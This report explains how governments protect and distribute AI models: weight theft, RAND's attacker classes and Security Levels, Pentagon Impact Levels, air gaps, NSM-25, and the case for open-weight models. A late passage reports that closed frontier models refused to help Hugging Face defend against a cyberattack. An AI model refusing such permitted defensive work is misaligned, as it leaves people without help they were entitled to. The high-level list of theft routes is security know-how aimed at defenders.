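# Protecting Sensitive AI Models and Spreading Commercial and Open Ones in Government

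## How governments hold and use AI models

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to search and summarise documents, write code and analyse intelligence. Private companies build most of the leading models, so an agency that wants one must agree with the supplier where the model will run, who may change it and which government data it may access. These are security decisions for military and intelligence agencies, because much of their work happens on classified networks and some of the models are worth stealing.

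Two aims, containment and distribution, affect how governments hold and use AI models. Containment means protecting a model's weights, methods and capabilities from outsiders or insiders who would take them, not restraining the model's own conduct. Distribution means making models from several suppliers available and adaptable across many agencies and networks. Containment requires few copies, few people and closed sites, while distribution requires many copies, common interfaces and fast approval. President Donald Trump ordered both in June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This raises the question of whether the same networks, contracts and computing sites can serve both aims and, where they cannot, which aim should take priority.

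### Weights, and what a stolen copy is worth

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the finished file can run the model without paying for the training. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) already took up terabytes when the US research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect them. A few commercial disks can hold that much, though the size also makes unauthorised copying easier to notice.

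AI models are worth stealing because they cost far more to train than to run. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are now old and prices have changed, but a thief still avoids the data collection, computing costs and research needed to produce a model.

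A company that runs its own model can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights. Few people need to read the weight file. Users get answers through an interface that doesn't have to expose the weights, although a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers alone, which is called distillation.

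### Open-weight and closed models

Guarding weights makes sense only while they are secret. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and change; US policy documents usually call such models "open-source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets others use the model under contract. RAND left published models out of its study because securing one copy of a file that anyone can download is pointless. A leak also makes protection pointless, and RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024.

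An agency with an open-weight model can install it on any suitable machine, modify it, and keep using it after a dispute with the developer. If the model is closed, the agency depends on the supplier for each new version. The Pentagon now buys both kinds. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, described open-source suppliers as "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

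When an agency trains an open-weight model further on secret records, the resulting model may reveal some of their contents. The agency therefore needs to protect that version, even though the original model needs no protection.

### Further training and connection to agency data

Fine-tuning trains a model further on an agency's own examples, which changes the model's weights. To do this, the agency needs access to the weight file or a supplier willing to do the work. The common alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the weights unchanged. Software searches the agency's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The agency can then replace the model without moving its documents, and a correction to a document can appear in the next answer.

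In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions describes how retrieval can disclose classified information. If one system indexes documents of several classification levels, a search may find a highly relevant document above the analyst's clearance, and the model may summarise it. The analyst then learns its contents without seeing the original. Wilcom would tag every document and fragment with its classification, and filter by the user's permissions before the model receives anything. Agencies often build separate "bins" of data instead, which he thinks duplicates data and loses context.

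His filter works on documents and cannot remove what a model has learned through fine-tuning, which any user might extract. An agency that fine-tunes a model on sensitive data therefore has to restrict who uses the model, as well as who reads the data.

### Enclaves, Impact Levels and the air gap

Since well before language models existed, the US government has classified information by the harm that disclosure would do, with "secret" and "top secret" as the upper grades, and has run separate networks for them. An enclave is a separately controlled computing environment, usually tied to one classification level or one agency. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a similar concept, the "security domain", which has one security policy and a single authority in charge.

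For cloud computing the Pentagon grades systems by Impact Level (IL). The definitions stand in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), DISA being the Pentagon's information technology agency:

- **IL2** covers public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity. Users connect over the internet, and the provider may serve ordinary commercial customers from the same cloud.
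- **IL4** covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires agencies to safeguard, and other mission data whose disclosure could do serious harm.
- **IL5** covers similar information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- **IL6** covers information up to secret. The provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other clouds.

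The guide defines no level above IL6. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with eight AI and cloud companies refer to both IL6 and "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense calls a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

One provider may serve several levels from different regions, which are groups of data centres that the provider runs as a unit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds approval at IL2 for its ordinary US regions, at IL4 and IL5 for its GovCloud, and at IL6 for its Secret Region. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. Each separated network that runs a closed model therefore needs its own copy of the weights.

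Impact Levels grade the data a system may hold, so an IL6 approval does not measure how well the system protects model weights from theft. RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, measure that protection.

The strictest separation is an air gap. The glossary of the CNSS (2015), the committee that sets policy for US national security systems, defines it as an interface between two systems with no physical connection, where data crosses only by hand and under human control. An air-gapped network can still link many machines and sites, as long as none of them connects to an outside network. ITPro's *What is an air gap and why do security teams use them?* notes that attackers sometimes breach air-gapped systems, for example through the networks that control their physical surroundings.

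Files still have to move between levels, and they do so through cross domain solutions. NIST's *cross domain solution* entry defines one as a controlled interface for manually or automatically accessing or transferring information between security domains. In the United States, the National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* maintains the security requirements for these devices and oversees their testing. Files moving to a more secret network, such as new models or software patches, need a check for malicious code, while files moving to a less secret one need a check for secrets. Models mostly move up. A model that an agency has trained further on secret data would be hard to move back down, because no reviewer can read its billions of numbers and certify that they reveal no secrets.

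### Three hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier hosts the model and the agency sends its questions to the supplier's machines. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes an early version, in which agencies working in Microsoft's government cloud could reach GPT-4 and other OpenAI models that stayed in the commercial cloud. The agency gets new versions quickly, but it can lose access just as quickly. Users of two Anthropic models lost access in June 2026, after the Commerce Department barred the company from distributing them to foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no option but to disable both models for everyone, Fortune reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

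A supplier can instead place a copy in a government cloud region. By April 2025 Microsoft was authorised to offer OpenAI's models at every US classification level, including in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Microsoft (2025). In 2026 the question of who can switch off a model in such a region went to court. The government argued that Anthropic could cut off its model Claude, or push harmful updates, during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and could provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). It also told a federal appeals court that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made these claims as a litigant, though they are consistent with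 the purpose of separating a model from outside networks. Even if they are true, a supplier can still apply slower pressure by withholding the next version.

Finally, a government can store the weights on its own hardware. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement, under which researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. Because o3 is a closed model, OpenAI has to trust the government to keep the weights secret on a computer OpenAI does not own, which would not be necessary for an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

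The table compares the arrangements for a closed model, and notes where an open-weight model differs.

| | Supplier hosts | Government cloud region | Government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the weights** | The supplier, with any cloud company it uses | The supplier keeps the original; the cloud company stores a copy in the region | The supplier keeps the original; the agency stores a copy |
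| **Who can update the model** | The supplier, at any time | The supplier provides the update; the government and the cloud company approve it | The agency installs what the supplier provides; it can change an open-weight model itself |
| **Who can switch it off** | The supplier, at once, by choice or under a government order | The government or the cloud company; whether the supplier can is in dispute | The agency; the supplier can only end the contract or stop providing new versions |
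| **Where someone could steal it** | The supplier's offices and data centres | The same places, the region's data centres and the transfer route | The supplier's sites, the agency's site and the transfer route |

An agency gains control over a closed model by putting a copy on government machines, but a thief can still try to steal the supplier's original, however well the agency guards its copy.

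### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists try to protect three properties of a system. A system has confidentiality if only authorised people can read what it holds, integrity if nobody has altered it without authority, and availability if it works when its users need it. The White House memorandum defines "AI security" by all three. Containment mainly requires confidentiality, distribution depends on availability, and both need integrity because a model that someone has tampered with can mislead every agency that relies on it.

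DISA sets a moderate standard of confidentiality and integrity for Impact Levels IL2 and IL4 and a high one for IL5 and IL6. It checks availability only against a general federal baseline, and an agency that needs higher availability has to write that into the contract.

GPT-4's move into the top-secret cloud shows how protecting data can delay access to a model. The public could use GPT-4 from March 2023. Microsoft spent about 18 months bringing it to an air-gapped cloud for top-secret data, according to Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'* (2024). When the company announced the deployment in May 2024, Pentagon officials still could not use the model because it lacked accreditation, DefenseScoop reported in *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). The service was authorised in early 2025, and by then, FedScoop reported, it offered a newer model,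 GPT-4o. The air gap kept secret data off the internet, but people cleared to work with that data waited almost two years for a tool the public already had. Wilcom calls this lag the "parity gap". The gap can shrink, though, and Microsoft has since brought GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds at what its *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* calls "unprecedented speed".

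## 2023 to 2024: protecting model weights from theft by states

AI companies always had a commercial reason to guard their weights. In 2023 governments began to see a national security reason as well. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit that November, cited the risks of misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. If a model could do serious harm in those fields, its theft would endanger people with no connection to the company. A Meta language model had already leaked online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed the "leak" of one of its models in January 2024.

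Some companies voluntarily committed to strengthening their safeguards, including security, as their models became more capable. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. These policies often named the kind of attacker a model should withstand, but RAND found no concrete plans in them for stopping that attacker. General security standards didn't fill the gap either. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lets each organisation define its own requirements, so two laboratories could both follow it and end up with very different protection.

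RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, written by six researchers and published in May 2024 after an interim report in 2023, was an attempt to supply the missing detail. It covers only how someone might steal, copy or mimic a model's weights, and excludes tampering, the theft of training data and source code, and the misuse of a model by its ordinary users.

### Five classes of attacker

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four more had worked at frontier AI organisations, so over half had worked in the kind of laboratory under study. The others were six government information security specialists, six specialists from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, one of the six authors, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company. Such companies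 benefit when laboratories spend more on security.

With these experts' help, the researchers divided attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it:

- **OC1, amateurs:** one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- **OC2, opportunistic professionals:** one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.
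- **OC3, criminal groups and insiders:** ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an employee who has far fewer resources but can already reach sensitive systems.
- **OC4, standard state operations:** 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year.
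- **OC5, top-priority state operations:** 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Even the most capable countries run only a handful.

The classes are points on a continuous scale, and the budgets are rough. Still, they let a laboratory say which attackers it expects its defences to stop, instead of only promising "strong security".

### The 38 attack vectors

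RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might steal model weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if it found a real-world case, if several experts reported cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely. Many of the documented cases come from banks, power plants and government agencies, so they show that a technique works, but not how often anyone has used it against an AI laboratory.

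Some attack vectors depend on zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor has not yet found or fixed. Buyers pay between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one. A 2017 RAND study found that outsiders typically take five years to detect a zero-day after an exploit developer discovers it. States can collect many of them. China, for example, requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the vendor. An attacker with two zero-days may still run into a second line of defence or a monitoring program, but one with 50 can often get past both.

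Forgotten copies of a model are easier to steal. Training leaves behind intermediate versions, researchers make temporary copies, and technical staff make backups that the security team may not know about. In one case RAND cites from outside AI, a thief stole a laptop on which a government employee kept copies of records on 17.5 million US veterans and active-duty personnel.

Isolating a network makes theft harder but doesn't rule it out. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected states behind all of them. One of RAND's experts said that unintended communication between secret or top-secret networks and the internet occurred about 300 times a year. That figure is one person's account, and RAND doesn't say how many networks it covers or whether any data escaped. Still, it suggests that an agency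 should test its air gap regularly.

Other attackers work through people. A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can pose as, for example, a campaigner for slower AI development, whom an employee might help even if they would never knowingly spy for that country. A state can also train agents to be attractive job applicants before it has chosen a target, because many organisations hire by similar criteria.

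Attackers can also combine routes. Electrical emissions or sounds from a computer carry too little information to reveal terabytes of weights, but they may reveal the key needed to decrypt them. Distillation, which copies a model from its answers, requires no access to the weight file.

For each vector, the researchers scored how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives one example from each category.

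| Category and number of vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorised code** (4) | Access to many zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Compromising credentials** (4) | Tricking employees, for instance by email | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Undermining access control** (4) | Flaws in the access control software | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Bypassing the main security system** (3) | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
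| **AI-specific attacks** (5) | Sabotaging machine learning software or chips before the laboratory uses them | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Unusual access to data or networks** (3) | Digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Physical access** (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Supply chain attacks** (3) | Vendors that hold the laboratory's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
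| **Human intelligence** (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of losing them. RAND also assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, apart from any specific defence the attack had to overcome. A well-protected laboratory should therefore do better than the table suggests.

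RAND calls an attack with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", although that score allows for success in up to one attempt in five. At those odds, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, and its OC4 class consists of operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year.

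### Judgement and measurement

Each score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of the expert opinions it collected, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they disagreed with. The researchers discarded an opinion only when known cases contradicted it. They then held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person, which may have corrected mistakes but can also draw people towards a common view.

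Experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed about side-channel attacks (which use the emissions described above), the use of zero-days in large numbers and the abilities of states in general. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific to AI were. RAND gives inconsistent counts of the vectors that only states can use, with eight in one chapter, "about a dozen" in the introduction and nine in its table of scores.

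Public evidence probably makes states look weaker than they are. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a reason to use expert judgement, since a count of publicly known cases would miss most of these attacks. But outsiders can't check the experts' judgements about the most capable attackers, for whom the scores matter most.

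### Five Security Levels

RAND defined one Security Level for each class of attacker and listed the minimum measures a system would need to reach it. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, meaning it was feasible for them, RAND included defences against it in the matching level. The measures are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures |
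|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights; access only for relevant staff, with a log; more than one proof of identity at login; commercial security software |
| **SL2** | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical security keys for login; controls on stray copies; security tests by outsiders |
| **SL3** | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | A few centrally managed storage locations; interfaces that make copying hard; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
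| **SL4** | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; confidential computing; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

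Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, keeps weights encrypted or isolated while a processor uses them, so even the machine's operator can't read them. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, but in mid-2024 it was still not ready for production use.

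RAND worded its claims more cautiously for the higher security levels. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it should stop, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND did not offer the levels as a standard. It relied on interviews, workshops and reading, and did not build a system to each level and attack it. It is therefore still a prediction that a laboratory with every SL4 measure would stop most OC4 operations.

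The levels also give a partial picture of laboratory security in mid-2024. Many of the experts understood that many organisations, including some outside frontier AI, already had many of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels. RAND thought that no laboratory could yet achieve SL5, even if it was willing to pay for it, and expected some of the work to take years and require help from the national security community. These judgements predate most of the work on an SL5 standard and on computing sites that resist theft.

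### Why the same measures recur

A thief needs only one working route to the weights, so a laboratory that patches its software perfectly can still lose them to a bribed employee. From SL3 upward, RAND recommends reducing the number of routes by storing weights centrally, giving fewer people access, hardening interfaces and running insider-threat programmes.

Central storage comes first because a security team can't monitor copies it doesn't know about. At SL3, researchers may not make their own copies. If the company wants another copy of the full weights, for example to open a new data centre, several people must approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

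Reducing the number of people with access helps against outsiders as well as insiders, because a hacker who steals an employee's login can do whatever that employee could do. RAND's SL3 benchmark would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on what they can take out, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the total with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

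Hardened interfaces let more people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND suggests three designs:

- **Reviewed functions only.** Ordinary users send text and receive text. Trusted researchers can also fine-tune the model through functions that don't reveal its weights. Reviewers have to look for indirect leaks, since a function that returns a single weight on request would give up the whole model to anyone who called it often enough.
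- **Free code, limited output.** Researchers run any code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave the machine.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers work with the weights without limits on a network that has no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

The output limit works because weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, 50 approved researchers can each take out 1 gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a 1-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. But a thief may not need the full file, because a compressed version or a part of the model could be good enough. RAND therefore recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption, one researcher would need just over eight years and all 50 would need two months, so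 limiting the number of accounts matters as much as limiting how much data each can take out.

RAND's examples conflict. It also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model, but a single researcher allowed a gigabyte a month could use 12. Some experts thought output limits would be very useful and inexpensive, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously harm legitimate work. RAND also concedes that much existing software, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, needs full access to the weights and fits none of the three designs.

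Even with good interfaces, a few people still need wide access, so RAND adds an insider-threat programme at SL3. The company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Pentagon report on employees convicted of removing data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports the training, though it doesn't show how many innocent employees behave the same way.

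Protecting weights becomes harder when a model leaves its developer. RAND's analysis included the case where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, as a government does when it holds a closed model on its own hardware. If ten agencies each hold a copy on a separate network, ten sites need guards, approved staff, hardened interfaces and trustworthy suppliers, and the weights may be only as safe as the least secure site. A shared site would need less protection overall, but the agencies would have to agree on who runs it and how to keep their data apart.

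### National Security Memorandum 25

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It addressed both the protection and the adoption of AI. NSPM-11 rescinded it in June 2026.

In NSM-25 the Biden administration judged that other countries were almost certainly trying to acquire American advances in AI for their own national security purposes. It named research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as their traditional methods, which overlap heavily with RAND's categories. Biden made it government policy to protect the AI work of companies, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence services, and to help them directly where necessary. He gave agencies three main tasks:

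- Within 90 days, the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes, so that agencies would get better at identifying foreign threats to US AI and related industries such as chipmaking.
- Within 180 days, ODNI and other agencies had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.
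- The committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies had to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use.

These tasks covered more than weights. An investor who learns how a laboratory trains its models may be able to build a similar one without stealing anything, and RAND's levels do little to prevent that. But the memorandum's section on foreign intelligence threats set no Security Level for laboratories and required nothing of them. It made the government better informed about theft and let the laboratories decide how much to spend on preventing it.

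NSM-25 told agencies to "harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards" for national security. The Biden administration expected that a shared, general-purpose AI capability could replace many of the single-task tools that agencies had built, and that agencies would have to reorganise to use it. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities and, where appropriate, build sites that could run frontier models. The Energy Department also had 180 days to start a pilot project on training, fine-tuning and running frontier-scale AI across separate computing and data sources.

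The two aims conflicted in hiring as well as in hardware. NSM-25 made bringing highly skilled foreign AI experts to the United States a national security priority, because the industry depended on them. RAND wanted fewer people to have access to the weights and closer checks on those who kept it. The memorandum required "appropriate vetting" of the people it would attract, which partly addressed this conflict. Laboratories could also hire widely and restrict access to the weights, if their interfaces were good enough for most researchers to work without that access.

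### Whether security against states is attainable

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought even the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The pessimists have a strong argument that a model in daily use is hard to protect. It has to run on processors to answer questions, so a company can't lock it away like an unused file. Users send it requests, engineers repair and update it, and suppliers deliver the hardware and software around it. Every contact is a possible way in for 1,000 specialists with years to look for one. RAND's SL5 design doesn't solve this, because it keeps weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND says companies need more research and development before they can serve users at SL5. It proposes sealed devices, similar to those that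 protect encryption keys, which would hold the weights and run the model through a narrow interface.

Past breaches support the pessimists too. Attackers have got into US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Some spies worked for years inside US agencies that had vetted them. A laboratory might also not adopt the full list of measures. Isolation and strict supplier rules slow research, so managers may settle for something weaker and still call it SL5. This worry is realistic, because RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

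Security can be worth having even if a state could eventually defeat it. By RAND's estimates, a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a laboratory can stop standard operations, the state has to use a top-priority one on it and give up another target. That operation may also take years, during which defenders may notice it or newer models may overtake the one being stolen.

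RAND's figures probably overstate the extra cost to the attacker, because a state that has already developed its tools can reuse them cheaply. The argument about time is weaker for governments. A general-purpose model loses much of its value to a thief as better ones appear, but secret records used to fine-tune a model may stay sensitive for decades, so a two-year delay does much less to protect them. The reply therefore justifies spending on securing commercial frontier models, but it gives an agency little reason to put the secrets it must keep longest into a model's weights when it could use retrieval instead.

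Supporters of open models have welcomed one implication of the pessimists' argument, that if capable states will get the weights anyway, keeping them secret mainly holds back everyone else. That goes too far on RAND's estimates, since SL3 and SL4 would still keep weights from criminals, insiders and most state operations. But the pessimists' argument does mean that a government shouldn't plan on the assumption that its rivals will never have the same model.

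## 2024 to 2025: the case for open models and several suppliers

RAND's Security Levels don't help an agency that wants to modify a model on its own or keep using one after a dispute with its supplier. In the summer of 2024, soon after RAND published the levels, two papers from Washington discussed open-weight models, which RAND had left out. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that critics expected to limit releases of these models, and the Commerce Department had to advise President Biden on whether the federal government should limit them too.

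Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, argued that the Pentagon, as a buyer, had a stake in the debate's outcome. He wrote the paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, after interviews and two private roundtables with officials, AI and defence companies, investors and academics. He called it a preliminary assessment and did not estimate what open models would save. He asked the Pentagon to start recording where its systems already used open models.

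Some of his arguments would hold even without published weights, if the Pentagon had a second closed supplier or if a closed supplier gave it a copy of the weights on good terms.

### Competition between suppliers

Dahlgren feared that the AI industry would consolidate the way the defence industry had. At a 1993 dinner known as the "Last Supper", Pentagon leaders told defence executives that shrinking budgets could not support them all, and a wave of mergers followed. The cost of training already favours large AI companies, and Dahlgren warned that rules against releasing models openly could speed up consolidation.

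The Pentagon can get competition on price and quality from several closed suppliers bidding against each other. Open weights also let small companies compete, because a company that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt a published one and bid for the work. Open weights strengthen the government's negotiating position too, since a closed supplier can't easily overcharge for something a free model does as well.

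But new open models also depend on large companies. Dahlgren conceded that well-resourced developers had built many of the competitive ones, and these developers can stop releasing them. Meta released the strongest open model in his comparison but later switched to a closed model, Muse Spark, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. An agency that relied on Meta's open models can keep the old weights, but it has to find a successor from another developer.

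### Maintenance by another contractor

Dahlgren put more weight on maintenance. The Pentagon has long struggled to repair equipment when only the manufacturer holds the technical data, so it now often demands that data in the contract. For its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winning one because the cheaper bid did not fully meet these requirements.

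Weights play a similar role for a model. Without them, a second contractor can't retune the model when conditions change or find out why its answers have gotten worse. Dahlgren thought closed developers were unlikely to hand their weights to another company for this work. Even if they did, the government might have to certify both the model's developer and the contractor that built the application.

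This is his strongest argument for open weights, because a second closed supplier would leave the agency with two models that only their makers can alter. The argument is weaker for an agency that leaves the model unchanged and connects it to documents through retrieval. That agency can switch models if its software works with more than one, so a second supplier is enough.

### Inspection

Anyone can test a published model for security flaws and study why it makes false statements. Dahlgren compared this with open-source software, which already runs on Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites. But nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as programmers read source code, and many developers of open models keep their training data private. Inspection may therefore miss deliberate tampering, a risk agencies have to consider when they bring in outside models.

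Government testers could inspect a closed model's weights too, if the contract allowed it. Publishing the weights lets many more people test the model, some of them hostile. A military that uses an open model has to assume that its adversaries have practised attacking an identical copy.

### Isolated networks and independence from the supplier

An agency can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer or certifying the developer's staff. This was a clear advantage in August 2024, when Pentagon officials were still waiting to use GPT-4 on top-secret data. Closed models have since reached classified networks too. To use a model on an isolated network, an agency now needs a willing supplier, but not necessarily an open model.

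To be independent of its supplier, the agency also needs a copy of the model that the supplier can't withdraw, and the right to keep using it. Most open models provide both, although some licences restrict commercial use. A second closed supplier also protects against a sudden cutoff if its model is already approved for the same network. The Pentagon had to test this when it replaced its main AI supplier in 2026.

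A second supplier may not help if every supplier refuses the same task. When Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, came under cyberattack in 2026, it tried to use closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that it used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A government has more bargaining power than Hugging Face and could negotiate looser safeguards in advance, but it would have to foresee the need.

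Dahlgren's last argument concerned specialised uses that large suppliers neglect. One example was embedding models, which retrieval systems often use to convert text into numbers so that they can find documents with similar meanings. Open embedding models led most rankings in 2024, which was a practical reason to choose them as long as they stayed ahead.

### NTIA's decision not to restrict open weights

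Biden had ordered the Commerce Department's study in October 2023. The department assigned it to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks.

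In NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of that report, the agency weighed three options:

- **Restrict release**, through bans, export controls, licences or a staged process that widens access gradually. This could keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states. It would also hinder outside safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models.
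- **Monitor the risks** and build the capacity to respond. This would leave the benefits of openness in place while the government learned more, but it would be expensive and could burden small companies with reporting duties.
- **Accept or promote openness**, for instance through subsidies or procurement rules. This would help small businesses and academics, but would limit the government's ability to understand the risks and reduce them.

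NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them "at this time", because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be justified.

Under the monitoring plan in NTIA's *Recommendations*, the government would choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider restricting the weights or taking other steps, such as controlling the materials needed to make a weapon.

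Closed models usually gain a capability before open ones, so NTIA wanted the government to test the leading closed models and track how long open ones took to catch up. It called this interval the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before any open model has the capability. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

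### Irrevocable release and marginal risk

The runway matters because nobody can recall published weights. A developer can delete them from a website, but people who have downloaded them can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer can't see how they use the model. Open weights free a foreign military from the supplier's control just as they free the Pentagon.

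Supporters of open release reply that only the marginal risk should count, meaning the harm that publication adds beyond what people could do anyway. NTIA adopted this test and required the risk to be greater than that of each of three alternatives: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models already available. In 2024 it found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear.

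The reply answers those who treat every misuse of an open model as a reason for a ban, but it doesn't show that the next release will be safe. Each release raises the baseline for the one after it, so a series of models could add a great deal of risk even if each model adds little. NTIA also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence for a restriction might come too late. The case for caution is therefore strongest for an open model that would be much more capable than those already published.

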